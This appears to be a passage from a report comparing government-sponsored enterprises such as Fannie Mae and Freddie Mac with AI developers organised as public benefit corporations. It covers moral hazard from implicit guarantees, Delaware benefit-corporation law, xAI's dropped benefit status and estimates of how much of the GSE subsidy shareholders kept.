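# Public mission, private profit: what government-sponsored enterprises show about AI developers

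## Public missions, private owners and government guarantees

A hybrid enterprise is a privately owned company with a public mission set out in a law, charter or agreement. Governments have used such companies to finance housing, farming and education, among other things, while keeping most of the cost off the public budget. The best-studied are the American government-sponsored enterprises (GSEs), which Congress chartered and gave special privileges. Two of them, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, buy home mortgages from lenders, which gives the lenders money to lend again. For decades investors assumed that the government would not let either company default, and in 2008 it rescued both.

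Some AI developers now also combine outside investors with a public mission. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each run their business through a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. Both state a mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Whether the troubles of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could appear at such companies depends a good deal on legal form and on how owners' judgement changes when someone else guarantees the company's debts, neither of which is specific to AI.

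### From government agency to ordinary company

The Congressional Research Service's *The Quasi Government* (2011) puts the number of hybrid bodies attached to the federal government in the hundreds and arranges them by how close they are to the executive branch. Until about 1960, Congress usually created an agency that answered to the president when it wanted a public task done. It took a looser approach in 1962, when it set up the Communications Satellite Corporation as a private, for-profit company. The report attributes the later popularity of hybrids partly to a wish to avoid creating another federal bureaucracy and to escape federal limits on staff numbers and pay. Supporters judge these bodies by their results, while critics worry about accountability, because the budget and management laws that discipline agencies mostly do not apply to them and their managers may follow their own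 interests.

GSEs go back to the lending institutions of the Great Depression. Congress created them because it believed that some borrowers, such as home buyers and farmers, could not get enough credit in the ordinary market. No general law sets out when a GSE should exist, and Congress designed each one separately. A 1990 budget statute defines a GSE as a federally chartered, privately owned financial institution whose owners elect a majority of its board. It lends or guarantees loans for limited purposes, and it borrows without the formal backing of the United States. It cannot tax or regulate, and its employees do not work for the government. The Congressional Research Service notes that some scholars think this definition omits an essential feature, which is investors' belief that the government would cover a GSE's debts anyway.

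Set beside the other forms that matter here, GSEs fall between the agency and the company that the government has sold:

| Form | Owners | Source of the mission | Privileges attached to it | Who can end the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency (NASA) | The public | Congress | Public money, legal powers | Congress |
| GSE (Fannie Mae) | Private shareholders, or the borrowers as a cooperative | Congress, in the charter | Special charter rights, cheaper borrowing | Congress |
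| Privatised enterprise (USEC, which enriched uranium) | Private shareholders, after a government sale | The law and contracts behind the sale | Whatever ties the sale left in place | Depends on those terms |
| PBC (Anthropic) | Private shareholders | The company itself, in its certificate of incorporation | None | The shareholders, by vote |
| Ordinary company | Private shareholders | No public mission required | None | Does not arise |

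The scale is a simplification, and companies can move along it. The student lender Sallie Mae began as a government-sponsored enterprise and later became an ordinary company. The Congressional Research Service counts an organization as a hybrid only if it has some legal tie to the federal government, so a public benefit corporation would not qualify.

The most important distinction in the table is between the GSE and the PBC. Congress gave the GSEs their mission and granted them privileges in return for it. It could confine Fannie Mae to mortgages and set it housing objectives because Fannie Mae held something valuable that only Congress could grant. A PBC writes its own mission and gets no privileges with it, not even a tax advantage. The incorporation guide *Non-Profit Corporation vs Public Benefit Corporation* explains that a PBC pays tax on its profits like any other business. No public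 body has therefore granted privileges in exchange for a PBC's mission, and none can demand on that basis that the company fulfil it. Because PBC status brings no privileges, lenders also have no reason to expect a rescue merely because a company is a PBC. If they come to expect one, it must be for another reason, such as the company's size, its government contracts or its importance to national security.

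### What a guarantee does to the owners' choice

An explicit guarantee is a legal promise by the government to pay. With deposit insurance, for example, the insurer repays a failed bank's depositors up to a limit. An implicit guarantee is investors' belief that the government would pay a company's debts even though no law requires it to. Both kinds let a company borrow more cheaply than its own prospects justify, and both change which risks its owners want to take.

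A hypothetical firm has 100 to invest, with 3 from its owners and 97 from lenders whose loans the government guarantees. Because the lenders face no risk, they accept 4% interest, so after a year the firm owes them 100.88. The firm can choose between two projects. The safe one pays a certain 104.5, which leaves the owners 3.62 after the lenders are repaid. The risky one pays 112 or 92 with equal chance, an average of 102, so anyone who had to bear the whole result would turn it down.

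The owners do not bear all of the risky project's losses. If the project pays 112, they repay the lenders and keep 11.12. If it pays 92, the firm fails and the owners get nothing, but they owe nothing more because shareholders can lose only what they put in. Their expected payoff is half of 11.12, or 5.56, which is more than 3.62. The government has to cover a shortfall of 8.88 half the time, so its expected loss is 4.44.

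Without the guarantee, lenders who know that the firm will choose the risky project also know that half the time they will recover only 92. To earn 4% on average, they must charge about 13% interest, for a repayment of 109.76 if the project succeeds. That leaves the owners 2.24 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of 1.12, so they choose the safe project.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
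|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 104.5 | 112 or 92 (average 102) |
| Owners expect, with the guarantee | 3.62 | 5.56 |
| Public expects to lose, with the guarantee | 0 | 4.44 |
| Owners expect, without the guarantee | 3.62 | 1.12 |

Moral hazard is the general tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. The example shows one form of it, risk shifting, in which owners choose a riskier project because they keep the gains while creditors or taxpayers bear the losses. The guarantee raises the owners' expected payoff from the risky project by 4.44, exactly the amount the public expects to lose. That amount is a transfer, but there is also waste, because the project the owners chose is worth 2.5 less on average than the safer one. Subsidy capture occurs when a government grants such support to help a third party, such as home buyers, and shareholders or managers keep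 it instead.

The example makes the lenders' position look easier than it is, because it assumes that they know which project the firm will choose and can hold it to that choice. Suppose that they lend at 4% on the owners' word that the money will go into the safe project. Once the owners have the loan, they do better by switching, and it is now the lenders who expect to lose 4.44. Suppose instead that the lenders fear a switch and require a repayment of 109.76 from the start. The safe project then cannot cover the debt, so the owners take the risky one, which is the only one that can leave them anything. Real lenders deal with this by writing restrictions into loan contracts, lending for short periods and watching what the firm does. A guarantee therefore does harm beyond lowering the interest rate, because it takes away the lenders' reason to watch.

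The owners' choice also depends heavily on leverage, the size of a company's assets or obligations relative to the owners' money that absorbs losses. The firm in the example has assets of about 33 times its equity. If it instead had 10 of equity and 90 of guaranteed debt, it would owe 93.6. The safe project would then leave the owners 10.9 and the risky one an expected 9.2, so they would prefer the safe one even with the guarantee in place. With these numbers, they prefer the risky project once equity falls below roughly 6.7. Supervisors rely on this effect when they require banks to hold more capital, and it works without repealing the guarantee.

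The guarantee does not have to be certain to distort the owners' choice. If lenders put the chance of a rescue at one half, they will ask for about 103.84, and the owners expect 4.08 from the risky project, more than the 3.62 they expect from the safe one. In this example, a perceived rescue chance of about 40% is enough to make the owners prefer the risky project. A government can therefore truthfully deny that it has promised anything, and the distortion will persist as long as lenders still think a rescue is likely enough.

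### What owners lose when a firm fails

Unlike the owners in the example, who can expect nothing after one year, most real owners can expect future profits. Economists call the value of those profits franchise value. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) defines it as the present value of the profits that a firm can expect to earn by staying in business. A bank's franchise value may come from efficiency, established lending relationships or access to markets that outsiders cannot easily enter.

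Suppose the firm's future profits, its franchise value, are worth 5 to its owners, who lose them if it fails. The safe project now gives the owners 8.62. The risky one gives them 16.12 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 8.06, so they choose the safe project even though the guarantee is still in place. They would do the same at any franchise value above 3.88.

There is some evidence that this restraint works in practice. *Banks with something to lose*, by three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared American banks from 1986 to 1994 using balance sheets and stock returns. Banks with high franchise value held more capital and less risky portfolios. This correlation fits the theory, though careful management might explain both the franchise value and the prudence. In *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997) added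 that where managers rather than owners make the decisions, the managers' own caution may offset some of the moral hazard created by deposit insurance. Managers usually have one job and one reputation at stake, while shareholders can spread their risk across many stocks. Pay that rises with the share price would bring managers' attitude to risk closer to that of shareholders.

Competition can reduce franchise value. Gan (2004) pointed out that the collapse of American savings institutions in the 1980s and the later financial crisis in Southeast Asia both followed liberalisation that had increased competition. Gan called this a casual observation, but theorists had already modelled how competition leads banks to bid up deposit rates, which shrinks their expected profits and leaves them with less to lose.

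Much of the GSEs' franchise value came from their government privileges. A charter that lowers borrowing costs and keeps rivals out gives owners a reason to gamble, but also a reason to protect the charter. Which incentive is stronger depends partly on what owners expect to happen in a rescue. If they expect the government to wipe out shareholders, the prospect of losing future profits still deters them from gambling. If they expect it to pay the creditors and leave shareholders in place, franchise value no longer restrains them. The restraint is also weakest when it is most needed, because a firm close to failure has few future profits left to protect.

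### Public benefit corporations in Delaware law

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its law governs their directors' duties. In a 2010 case between eBay and the directors of craigslist, the classified-advertising site, a Delaware court held that directors who choose a for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders. According to the law firm Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), directors of an ordinary company may consider other people's interests only as far as those interests align with stockholders' long-term wealth.

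Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation (PBC) in August 2013. Under the current statute, *Public Benefit Corporations* in the Delaware Code, a company becomes a PBC by stating in its certificate of incorporation that it is one and naming at least one specific public benefit. The benefit can be almost any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on people or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders, including artistic, medical, religious and technological effects. The statute does not provide for an outside body to approve the choice.

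Directors must then run the company in a way that balances three things, which the statute does not rank:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit in the certificate.

The same statute gives directors broad protection when they strike that balance. They owe no duty to the people the mission is meant to serve. A balancing decision satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and do not decide something that no person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. Owning the company's stock does not by itself count as a conflict. Since 2020, a failure to balance has not counted as bad faith or disloyalty unless there is a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. Bad faith and disloyalty are the main grounds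 on which a Delaware director can be personally liable for damages. A board that gave nearly everything to the stockholders could probably defend itself as easily as one that gave a great deal to the mission.

Few people can challenge the balance in court. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the stock trades on a national exchange, $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $50 billion, 2% is $1 billion, so only the largest investors could sue. Many more stockholders could sue if the company were listed, but no one else could, and stockholders may not want the mission to come before their returns.

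*The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026), an essay on OpenAI's restructuring, suggests that Delaware's attorney general could in principle sue if the company departed from its duty to humanity. Such a suit probably could not enforce the balance itself, because the Delaware Code applies the share requirement to any type of action brought for that purpose. The attorney general has a firmer basis for acting at OpenAI because a nonprofit controls the company and state attorneys general oversee charities. That basis is missing for a PBC without a nonprofit above it.

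Disclosure requirements are also limited. A PBC must report to its stockholders at least every two years on its public benefit objectives, how it measures progress and how much it has made. It chooses the measures itself. It does not have to publish the report or have anyone check it unless its certificate of incorporation or bylaws require that.

Dropping the status has become much easier because legislators, wanting more companies to adopt it, lowered the vote required both to adopt and to abandon it. In 2013 the law required approval from 90% of the shares of every class. Legislators reduced this to two-thirds in 2015 and to a simple majority of the voting stock in 2020, although a company may set a higher threshold in its charter. Potter Anderson attributes the 2015 change partly to concern that companies could not get such a high vote and partly to a desire to see the form more widely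 used. The 2020 change came as companies' social effects were drawing more attention.

### How xAI gave up its status

The AI developer xAI, which Elon Musk founded, shows how quietly a company can give up public-benefit status. xAI began in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary for-profit company. In April 2023 it amended its charter to become a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the PBC, with the purpose of creating a "material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it amended the charter again to end that status. This chronology comes from *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), which relies on corporate filings that the nonprofit LASST reported in August 2025. It is part of an index in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades the safety practices of AI companies.

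xAI had been a benefit corporation for about thirteen months when it gave up that status, and more than a year passed before the change became widely known. In the meantime, xAI still described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation, first in November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, and as late as May 2025. Those proceedings concerned OpenAI's own move away from its nonprofit origins.

Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one way. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* reported that a Nevada benefit corporation must publish an annual report on its public impact and have an outsider assess its compliance. The annual report should have made it harder for xAI to drop its benefit corporation status unnoticed, yet outsiders didn't notice until 2025. The filings establish xAI's legal status over time, but not whether its management would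 have built or released anything differently under the old charter.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, took over xAI in early 2026. The business adopted its new name in July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that Musk told a jury in April 2026 that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that this applied to xAI.

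No GSE could have left in this way. Fannie Mae's mission was part of a federal statute, so its shareholders could not have dropped it without persuading Congress. xAI is at the opposite extreme, a young private company closely tied to one founder, so it is weaker evidence about companies whose charters give somebody other than the shareholders a say.

### Does the form bind anyone?

The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, think the benefit corporation does very little. It relies on a statement of purpose, directors' duties and disclosure, and they think none of these would stop a company from using the public as a "mere pretext" for profit. When OpenAI was reportedly considering the form, they wrote that it would be a "fig leaf". Latsonas adds that Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the required balance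 demands, so companies can benefit from the form's reputation while still putting shareholders first. Even Greg Curtis, who runs the nonprofit that holds most of the stock of the clothing company Patagonia, one of the best-known PBCs, told Latsonas that the form can slip into "greenwashing completely" and that having several aims to invoke can shield a board from real scrutiny.

The reply is that the form was designed to give boards permission, and that this permission has value. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, write that PBC status lets a board pursue stockholders' financial interests and a public mission at the same time. They advised Anthropic on its structure as outside counsel, so they have a professional stake in the argument, but the legal point does not depend on that. The law firm Mintz, in *Is a Public Benefit Corporation Right for Your Mission-Driven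 Business?* (2022), gives the example of two rival takeover bids. A PBC's board could accept the lower bid because that bidder fits the mission better, while an ordinary company's board might have to take the higher one. An AI developer's board that delayed a profitable product on safety grounds would have a similar defence, although ordinary boards already have wide discretion over day-to-day business and could often justify a delay as good for the company in the long run. The extra discretion is probably greatest in a sale, or where a board openly admits that it is giving up profit.

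The two sides disagree less than it seems, since both accept that the statute allows directors to favour the mission but does not require them to. The effect of that permission depends on who the directors are and who can replace them. In this respect a plain PBC resembles a GSE more than their different origins would suggest, because private owners normally elect most of the board in both. McDonnell and Rozenshtein see more promise in OpenAI and Anthropic because a nonprofit chooses OpenAI's directors, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic gains the power to elect most of that company's directors. Anthropic's own lawyers appear to take the same view of the plain PBC. Morley and colleagues describe PBC status as only the company's first step and the trust as its main innovation.

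## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: how an implicit guarantee became shareholder profit

The federal government set up Fannie Mae in 1938 as a corporation that it owned outright, to buy mortgages from lenders. In 1968 Congress turned it into a GSE with private owners. Two years later Congress created Freddie Mac, at first as part of the Federal Home Loan Bank System, a network of cooperatives that lent to savings institutions. Shares in both companies later traded on the New York Stock Exchange. The president of the United States appointed a minority of each company's directors.

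The companies had a real problem to solve. *Assessing the Public Costs and Benefits of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac* (Phaup 1996), a study for the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), describes how a home buyer with a steady income and a down payment could be refused a loan because local lenders had run out of money. Lenders relied on local deposits, and many could not open branches elsewhere. Fast-growing Florida and California were short of funds, while parts of the upper Midwest and East had more than they could lend. Federal ceilings on deposit interest made the shortages worse, because savers moved their money into Treasury securities whenever market rates rose above the ceiling. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac joined the local markets to the national one by selling bonds to investors anywhere and buying mortgages everywhere.

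Fannie Mae got private owners largely for budgetary reasons. In the Furman Center's *GSE Subsidy Abuse*, a former chief executive of Freddie Mac explains that the Johnson administration was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes, and that private ownership took Fannie Mae's debt off the federal budget. The administration also wanted to keep mortgage rates from rising, so Fannie Mae had to keep borrowing at close to the government's rate. An explicit Treasury guarantee would have kept its borrowing rate low, but would have made it harder to argue that the debt no longer belonged to the government. Congress instead gave the company privileges that suggested federal backing without promising it, and later gave Freddie Mac the same ones.

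### Privileges that outweighed the disclaimer

By the 1990s the two companies had these advantages over an ordinary financial firm:

- The Treasury could lend each of them up to $2.25 billion.
- They paid no state or local income tax.
- They did not have to register their securities with the Securities and Exchange Commission or pay its fees.
- The Federal Reserve handled payments on their securities and could buy their debt in its own market operations.
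- Federally chartered banks could hold unlimited amounts of their debt, and could use it as collateral for public deposits.
- Banks needed less than half as much capital against their mortgage securities as against private ones.

In *Federal Subsidies and the Housing GSEs*, a second CBO study published in 2001, Lucas and Phaup estimated that the two companies directly saved about $940 million on taxes, registration and credit-rating fees in 2000. The privileges were worth more than this because they led investors to believe that the government would back the companies' debt, even though every prospectus stated that the securities were "not guaranteed by the United States". Lucas and Phaup suggested that investors might reason that the government would not have exempted risky securities from the rules that protect public and private money. The companies' credit lines encouraged the same belief,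 although they totalled only $4.5 billion and could have covered less than half of one per cent of the more than $1 trillion the companies owed in 2000.

Investors also had a precedent for trusting the implicit guarantee. Fannie Mae had funded long-term mortgages with short-term debt, and when mortgage rates rose from 9% in 1977 to 14.7% in 1982, it had to replace its old debt at rates higher than its old mortgages earned. By the early 1980s the mortgages were worth $10 billion less than the debt. Investors still kept lending to it at relatively low rates until interest rates fell and it recovered. An ordinary finance company insolvent by this measure would probably have lost its credit. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also borrowed at lower rates than their own finances justified. In 1997 and 2001 the rating agency Standard & Poor's judged that on their own strength they deserved AA-, three steps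 below the top grade, yet they borrowed more cheaply than companies with the top grade.

### Two ways to earn money from a mortgage

Both companies ran two businesses. In the guarantee business, each company pooled mortgages and sold investors mortgage-backed securities, which are shares in the homeowners' payments. If a homeowner defaulted, the company paid the investors what they were owed. Around 2000, it charged an annual fee of about 0.20% of the loan for this guarantee, or $200 on a $100,000 mortgage. The investors bore the remaining risks, chiefly that interest rates would change.

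In the portfolio business, the company sells its own bonds to buy mortgages or mortgage-backed securities, which it keeps. It earns the difference between the interest it receives and the interest it pays. Fannie Mae reported a difference of 0.90 percentage points for 1999, or $900 a year on the same $100,000. The company bears interest-rate risk as well as the risk of default, and it can lose money whether rates rise or fall. If rates rise, short-term borrowing becomes more expensive, as it did around 1980. If rates fall, homeowners pay off their loans early and take out cheaper ones, while the company still owes interest on its older bonds. The companies hedged many of these risks, which reduced their profits.

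Fannie Mae had always held mortgages, while Freddie Mac at first mostly guaranteed them, so Freddie Mac was hurt much less when interest rates rose. During the 1980s Fannie Mae expanded its guarantee business and slowed the growth of its exposure to interest rates. In the 1990s both companies shifted towards holding mortgages in their own portfolios.

### Why a small advantage produced a large return

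The portfolio was attractive because it needed so little of the shareholders' money. Fannie Mae's equity was about 3% of its assets at the end of 2000. According to its 1999 annual report, its mortgages yielded 7.08% on average and its debt cost 6.18%. Lucas and Phaup estimated that the companies' special status lowered their borrowing rates by 0.41 percentage points, so Fannie Mae would have paid about 6.59% without it. The table applies these rates to $100 of mortgages.

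| | With the advantage, $3 of equity | Without it, $3 of equity | Without it, $8 of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest received | $7.08 | $7.08 | $7.08 |
| Interest paid | $5.99 | $6.39 | $6.06 |
| Left over | $1.09 | $0.69 | $1.02 |
| Left over, as a share of equity | 36% | 23% | 13% |

These returns are before running costs, bad loans and tax. The advantage is worth only 40 cents a year, but it adds 13 percentage points to the shareholders' return because they have put in only $3. The last column allows for a second benefit, since lenders would have required more equity without the guarantee. *The GSE Implicit Subsidy and the Value of Government Ambiguity* (Passmore, 2005), a Federal Reserve staff paper, estimated that as purely private firms the companies would have needed equity of 8% to 10% of their assets. A firm with that much equity would probably pay a little less than 6.59%,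 so the true figure in that column would be somewhat higher.

Fannie Mae told the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) that the right spread was 0.78 points, not 0.90, which would lower the first return in the table to about 32%. The CBO answered that it had taken 0.90 from Fannie Mae's own annual report. The returns that the companies reported were high, averaging 24.3% of equity a year at Fannie Mae and 23.5% at Freddie Mac from 1995 to 2000.

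### Thin capital and growing portfolios

Congress set the companies' minimum capital in 1992 at 2.5% of the assets they held and 0.45% of the mortgages they guaranteed for others. International standards at the time required banks to have capital equal to 4% of their home mortgages. A bank therefore needed $40,000 of capital to hold $1 million of mortgages, while Fannie Mae needed $25,000 to hold them or $4,500 to guarantee them.

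There was a case for requiring less capital against guarantees, because the investors bore the interest-rate risk. Passmore accepted that a company that only guaranteed mortgages would need much less capital. Defaults on the mortgages the companies bought were also rare. Passmore estimated that Fannie Mae's credit losses in 2002 were about 0.005% of the mortgages it guaranteed, so capital of 0.45% would have covered ninety such years. But capital exists to cover unusually bad years, and the former Freddie Mac chief executive, with hindsight, calls the 0.45% rule a giant policy mistake.

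Because creditors relied on the government, the legal minimum for capital was almost the only limit on leverage, and politicians rather than lenders set it. Thin capital also gave the owners a stronger incentive to take risks whose losses would fall on others.

The portfolios then grew much faster than the guarantee business. Between 1990 and 2000, the mortgage securities that the companies guaranteed but did not own roughly doubled, from $604 billion to $1,283 billion. The companies' debt, which mainly funded the portfolios, grew about sevenfold, from $154 billion to $1,070 billion. By 2005 the portfolios had reached almost $1.6 trillion, about twice the size of the Federal Reserve's balance sheet.

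Much of what the companies bought was securities they had already guaranteed. These purchases returned the interest-rate risk to their own books after the original sale had moved it to investors. They also did little for home buyers, whose loans were already funded. Passmore argued that the companies could have sold most of these holdings to the public and still bought just as many mortgages, with little effect on mortgage rates.

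The companies always said, with some justification, that the portfolios helped to lower mortgage rates. Lucas and Phaup credit them with buying mortgages in Texas in the late 1980s and New England in the mid-1990s, when housing markets there were in distress. In financial scares, investors also rushed into government-backed debt, which made the companies' borrowing cheaper relative to mortgage rates, and the companies appear to have bought more mortgages at those times. On these occasions, buying mortgages was profitable and also steadied the market. But the portfolios also kept growing in calm years.

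No public body set the size of the subsidy, which grew with every bond the companies sold. In May 2001, the director of the Congressional Budget Office told a House committee that the subsidy did not appear in the budget as spending and that the companies' own actions largely determined its size.

### How much reached home buyers

To estimate how much of the subsidy the companies kept, economists had to work out how much the companies' status reduced their borrowing costs and how much the companies lowered mortgage rates. To estimate the effect on mortgage rates, they used the legal limit on the size of loans the companies could buy, which was $275,000 for a single-family home in 2001. Loans within the limit are called conforming mortgages, and loans above it are called jumbo mortgages. Rates on jumbo mortgages give a rough idea of what rates would have been without the companies.

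Phaup's 1996 study estimated that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac saved $6.5 billion in 1995, based on an advantage of about 0.70 percentage points on $384 billion of outstanding debt and 0.40 points on $945 billion of outstanding mortgage securities. Home buyers received $4.4 billion of the savings through mortgage rates that were 0.35 points lower. The companies kept $2.1 billion, more than 40% of their pre-tax earnings. Phaup called them a "spongy conduit" that soaked up nearly $1 for every $2 it delivered.

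Lucas and Phaup changed the method in 2001. They counted only the business that the companies added or renewed during a year, but included the savings it would bring in later years, discounted to present value. They reasoned that when a company sells a bond or a buyer takes out a mortgage, the lower rate is fixed for years. They assumed that mortgages lasted about seven years on average, because people move or refinance. To measure the borrowing advantage, they used a comparison of the GSEs' new bonds with those of 70 large financial firms rated AA or A, which showed a gap of 0.47 percentage points on long-term debt. They assumed a gap of 0.15 points on short-term debt, which they took to be a fifth of the total, and this gave an average gap of 0.41 points.

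On this basis, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac received $10.6 billion in 2000. They passed $6.7 billion to home buyers and kept $3.9 billion, or 37%. Mortgage rates were about 0.25 percentage points lower, which saved a family with a $100,000 loan about $250 in the first year. The companies kept 0.16 points of their advantage on debt but only 0.05 points on guaranteed securities. A dollar in the portfolio was therefore worth about three times as much to shareholders as a dollar of guaranteed securities, which helps to explain why the portfolios grew so quickly. The 0.05 figure is weaker than the others because Lucas and Phaup took it from earlier analyses by the Treasury and by a consultant hired by Fannie Mae.

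They also tested how much the results depended on their assumptions. The total subsidy for all the housing GSEs, including the Federal Home Loan Banks, was $13.6 billion. It would have been $3.2 billion lower with a borrowing advantage of 0.26 points and $3.2 billion higher with one of 0.56 points, both within the margin of error. If mortgage rates had fallen by 0.15 points rather than 0.25, home buyers would have gained about half as much. The total kept rising, and the Congressional Budget Office's *Updated Estimates of the Subsidies to the Housing GSEs* put it at $23 billion for 2003. National Mortgage News' *Fannie and Freddie federal subsidies soar* reported that the part Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept had risen to $6.3 billion.

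Passmore asked how much of the companies' stock-market value came from their tie to the government. The shareholders' gain in any year is

Shareholders' gain from the implicit guarantee equals (1 − tax rate) × (borrowing advantage × debt + extra guarantee fees + value of the exemptions − reduction in mortgage rates × mortgages bought).

With the paper's starting values, the second bracket comes to roughly $5 billion, which is $5.6 billion from cheaper debt plus about $1.4 billion from the fees and exemptions, minus about $1.9 billion that goes to home buyers. Passmore projected such gains over 25 years and discounted them to the present. Because the inputs were uncertain, he ran 1,998 simulations that combined conditions from 74 actual months with different assumptions about mortgage rates, guarantee fees and the companies' eventual market share.

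In the median simulation, the total subsidy was $149 billion. Home buyers received $33 billion of it, and shareholders kept $79 billion after tax, about two-thirds of the companies' market value. The shareholders' gain ranged from $53 billion to $106 billion in the middle 80% of simulations. The government recovered most of the rest of the subsidy through taxes. Passmore found that the companies lowered mortgage rates by only about 0.07 percentage points, which saved a typical homeowner $63 a year after tax.

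| | Phaup | Lucas and Phaup | Passmore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the estimate covers | Savings in 1995 | Present value of business from 2000 | Present value of 25 years of savings |
| Advantage on debt (percentage points) | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Reduction in mortgage rates (percentage points) | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Total subsidy | $6.5 billion | $10.6 billion | $149 billion |
| Kept by the companies or their shareholders | $2.1 billion (32%) | $3.9 billion (37%) | $79 billion after tax (53%) |

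The dollar amounts differ mainly because the studies cover different periods. The two later studies agree closely on the borrowing advantage but disagree about mortgage rates, by more than the last row suggests, because only Passmore's figure is after tax. Before tax, nearly four-fifths of Passmore's total did not reach home buyers. Passmore objected that the CBO's comparison of jumbo and conforming loans did not allow for other influences on the gap between them. Someone who borrows slightly more than the conforming limit could usually save money by borrowing slightly less. Those who do not may have financial difficulties that lenders can see but researchers cannot, and they would pay more even if Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not exist. That is a good reason to think the CBO's estimate of 0.25 points is too high, but Passmore's own estimate was imprecise, with a standard deviation of about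 0.03 points on an effect of 0.07.

Evidence from inside Freddie Mac fits the view that shareholders kept a large share of the benefit of the implicit guarantee. The former chief executive commissioned an analysis of the portfolio's profits, which found that nearly all of them came from cheap debt and little, if any, from skill in choosing investments. The article that reports this analysis estimates that cheap debt accounted for $5.4 billion of the two companies' $10.1 billion pre-tax profit in 2005. That estimate assumes that none of the borrowing advantage reached home buyers, and it uses a figure of 0.40 percentage points that the CBO published much later for the Federal Home Loan Banks.

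The portfolio's profits benefited executives as well as shareholders because executives received much of their pay in stock, as the journalist Bethany McLean points out in Chicago Booth Review's *Will Privatizing the Mortgage Giants Solve the Housing Crisis?* (2025). Franklin Raines, who ran Fannie Mae, earned $91.1 million from 1998 to 2004. The companies' boards based pay on that of firms with similar assets, although those firms typically had at least ten times as many employees and far more lines of business.

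### How the companies replied

The companies' best-known reply was that they cost the public nothing. Feldman (1996), in *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the housing subsidy trail*, quotes the heads of both companies telling Congress so that spring, with James Johnson of Fannie Mae claiming "absolutely no cost to the taxpayer". The companies did receive no payments from the budget, but Phaup answered that a government that gives free hydropower to an aluminium producer also spends no cash, yet gives up something that others would pay for. The estimates left out the expected cost of a rescue. Lucas and Phaup considered it beyond their study's scope and likely to be small under current law, because the government had made no explicit commitment. In 2008 the government rescued both companies anyway, with taxpayers' money.

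The companies also objected to the estimated size of the borrowing advantage, and some of their objections were right. The 1996 study assumed an advantage of 1.05 points on callable debt, which the borrower may repay early, and the companies called this implausible. The study also assumed the same advantage for short-term debt as for long-term debt. The 2001 study gave callable debt the same advantage as other long-term debt and lowered the figure for short-term debt, which helps explain why the overall estimate fell from 0.70 to 0.41 points.

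The two sides never agreed on how to treat debt that the companies had converted from short-term to long-term through swap contracts. Short-term borrowing made up 41% of Fannie Mae's debt and 49% of Freddie Mac's at the end of 1999, but only 13% and 7% after the swaps. The companies said the converted debt carried only the small short-term advantage. Lucas and Phaup replied that the companies would then be giving up a long-term advantage of 0.47 points for a short-term one of 0.15, which a profit-seeking firm was unlikely to do.

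The companies also argued that investors accepted lower interest partly because the companies' bonds were liquid, meaning easy to sell, and that this liquidity reflected efficient management. Lucas and Phaup thought the guarantee created most of the liquidity, as government backing does for Treasury bonds, and noted that the private firms in their comparison also worked to make their bonds easy to trade. They conceded that their estimate was too high to the extent that the companies were better at this. They also listed assumptions that lowered it, such as ignoring that the companies borrowed more when their advantage was largest. In July 2001 the Congressional Budget Office complained that the companies challenged only the assumptions that hurt their case.

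Fannie Mae also claimed that competition forced it to pass on the whole subsidy. As evidence, it said that the two companies held only 22.7% of the country's fixed-rate home mortgages. That share left out the mortgages they guaranteed, and the national total included many that they could not buy or that federal agencies already insured. Lucas and Phaup corrected for this and found that the companies financed 71% of fixed-rate conforming mortgages. *The Future of the Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (Jaffee and Quigley 2013) describes the two as a powerful duopoly. With so few rivals, neither faced enough competition to force it to pass on the whole subsidy.

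Critics of the Federal Reserve research objected mostly to its low estimate of how much Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac reduced mortgage rates. Passmore's first version, published in December 2003, drew what Builder's *Faulty Equation* called a "firestorm of criticism" from housing and investment analysts. Fannie Mae argued in its studies that the companies had lowered rates on all conforming mortgages, including those that other lenders kept. Passmore replied that a lender that gets a better price for the loans it sells to Fannie Mae has no reason to charge less on its other loans. The estimate was almost unchanged in the revised paper.

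Another defence was that shareholders had earned the part of the subsidy they kept. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2001, one speaker said that the companies passed on about two-thirds of their subsidy and that the rest rewarded them for lowering housing costs without government funding. This is a stronger argument than the claim of zero cost, since Congress had chosen to use private owners, who need some return. But it does not show that the reward had to be so large. Lucas and Phaup thought that home buyers could have had the same benefit, with less going to shareholders, if the government had limited the portfolios, charged a fee for the guarantee, or let other firms bid for the same privileges. Phaup had already suggested a fee in 1996, on the companies' debt but not on their guaranteed securities, so that it would fall on the portfolios.

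## Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac: lobbying, accounting manipulation and a weak regulator

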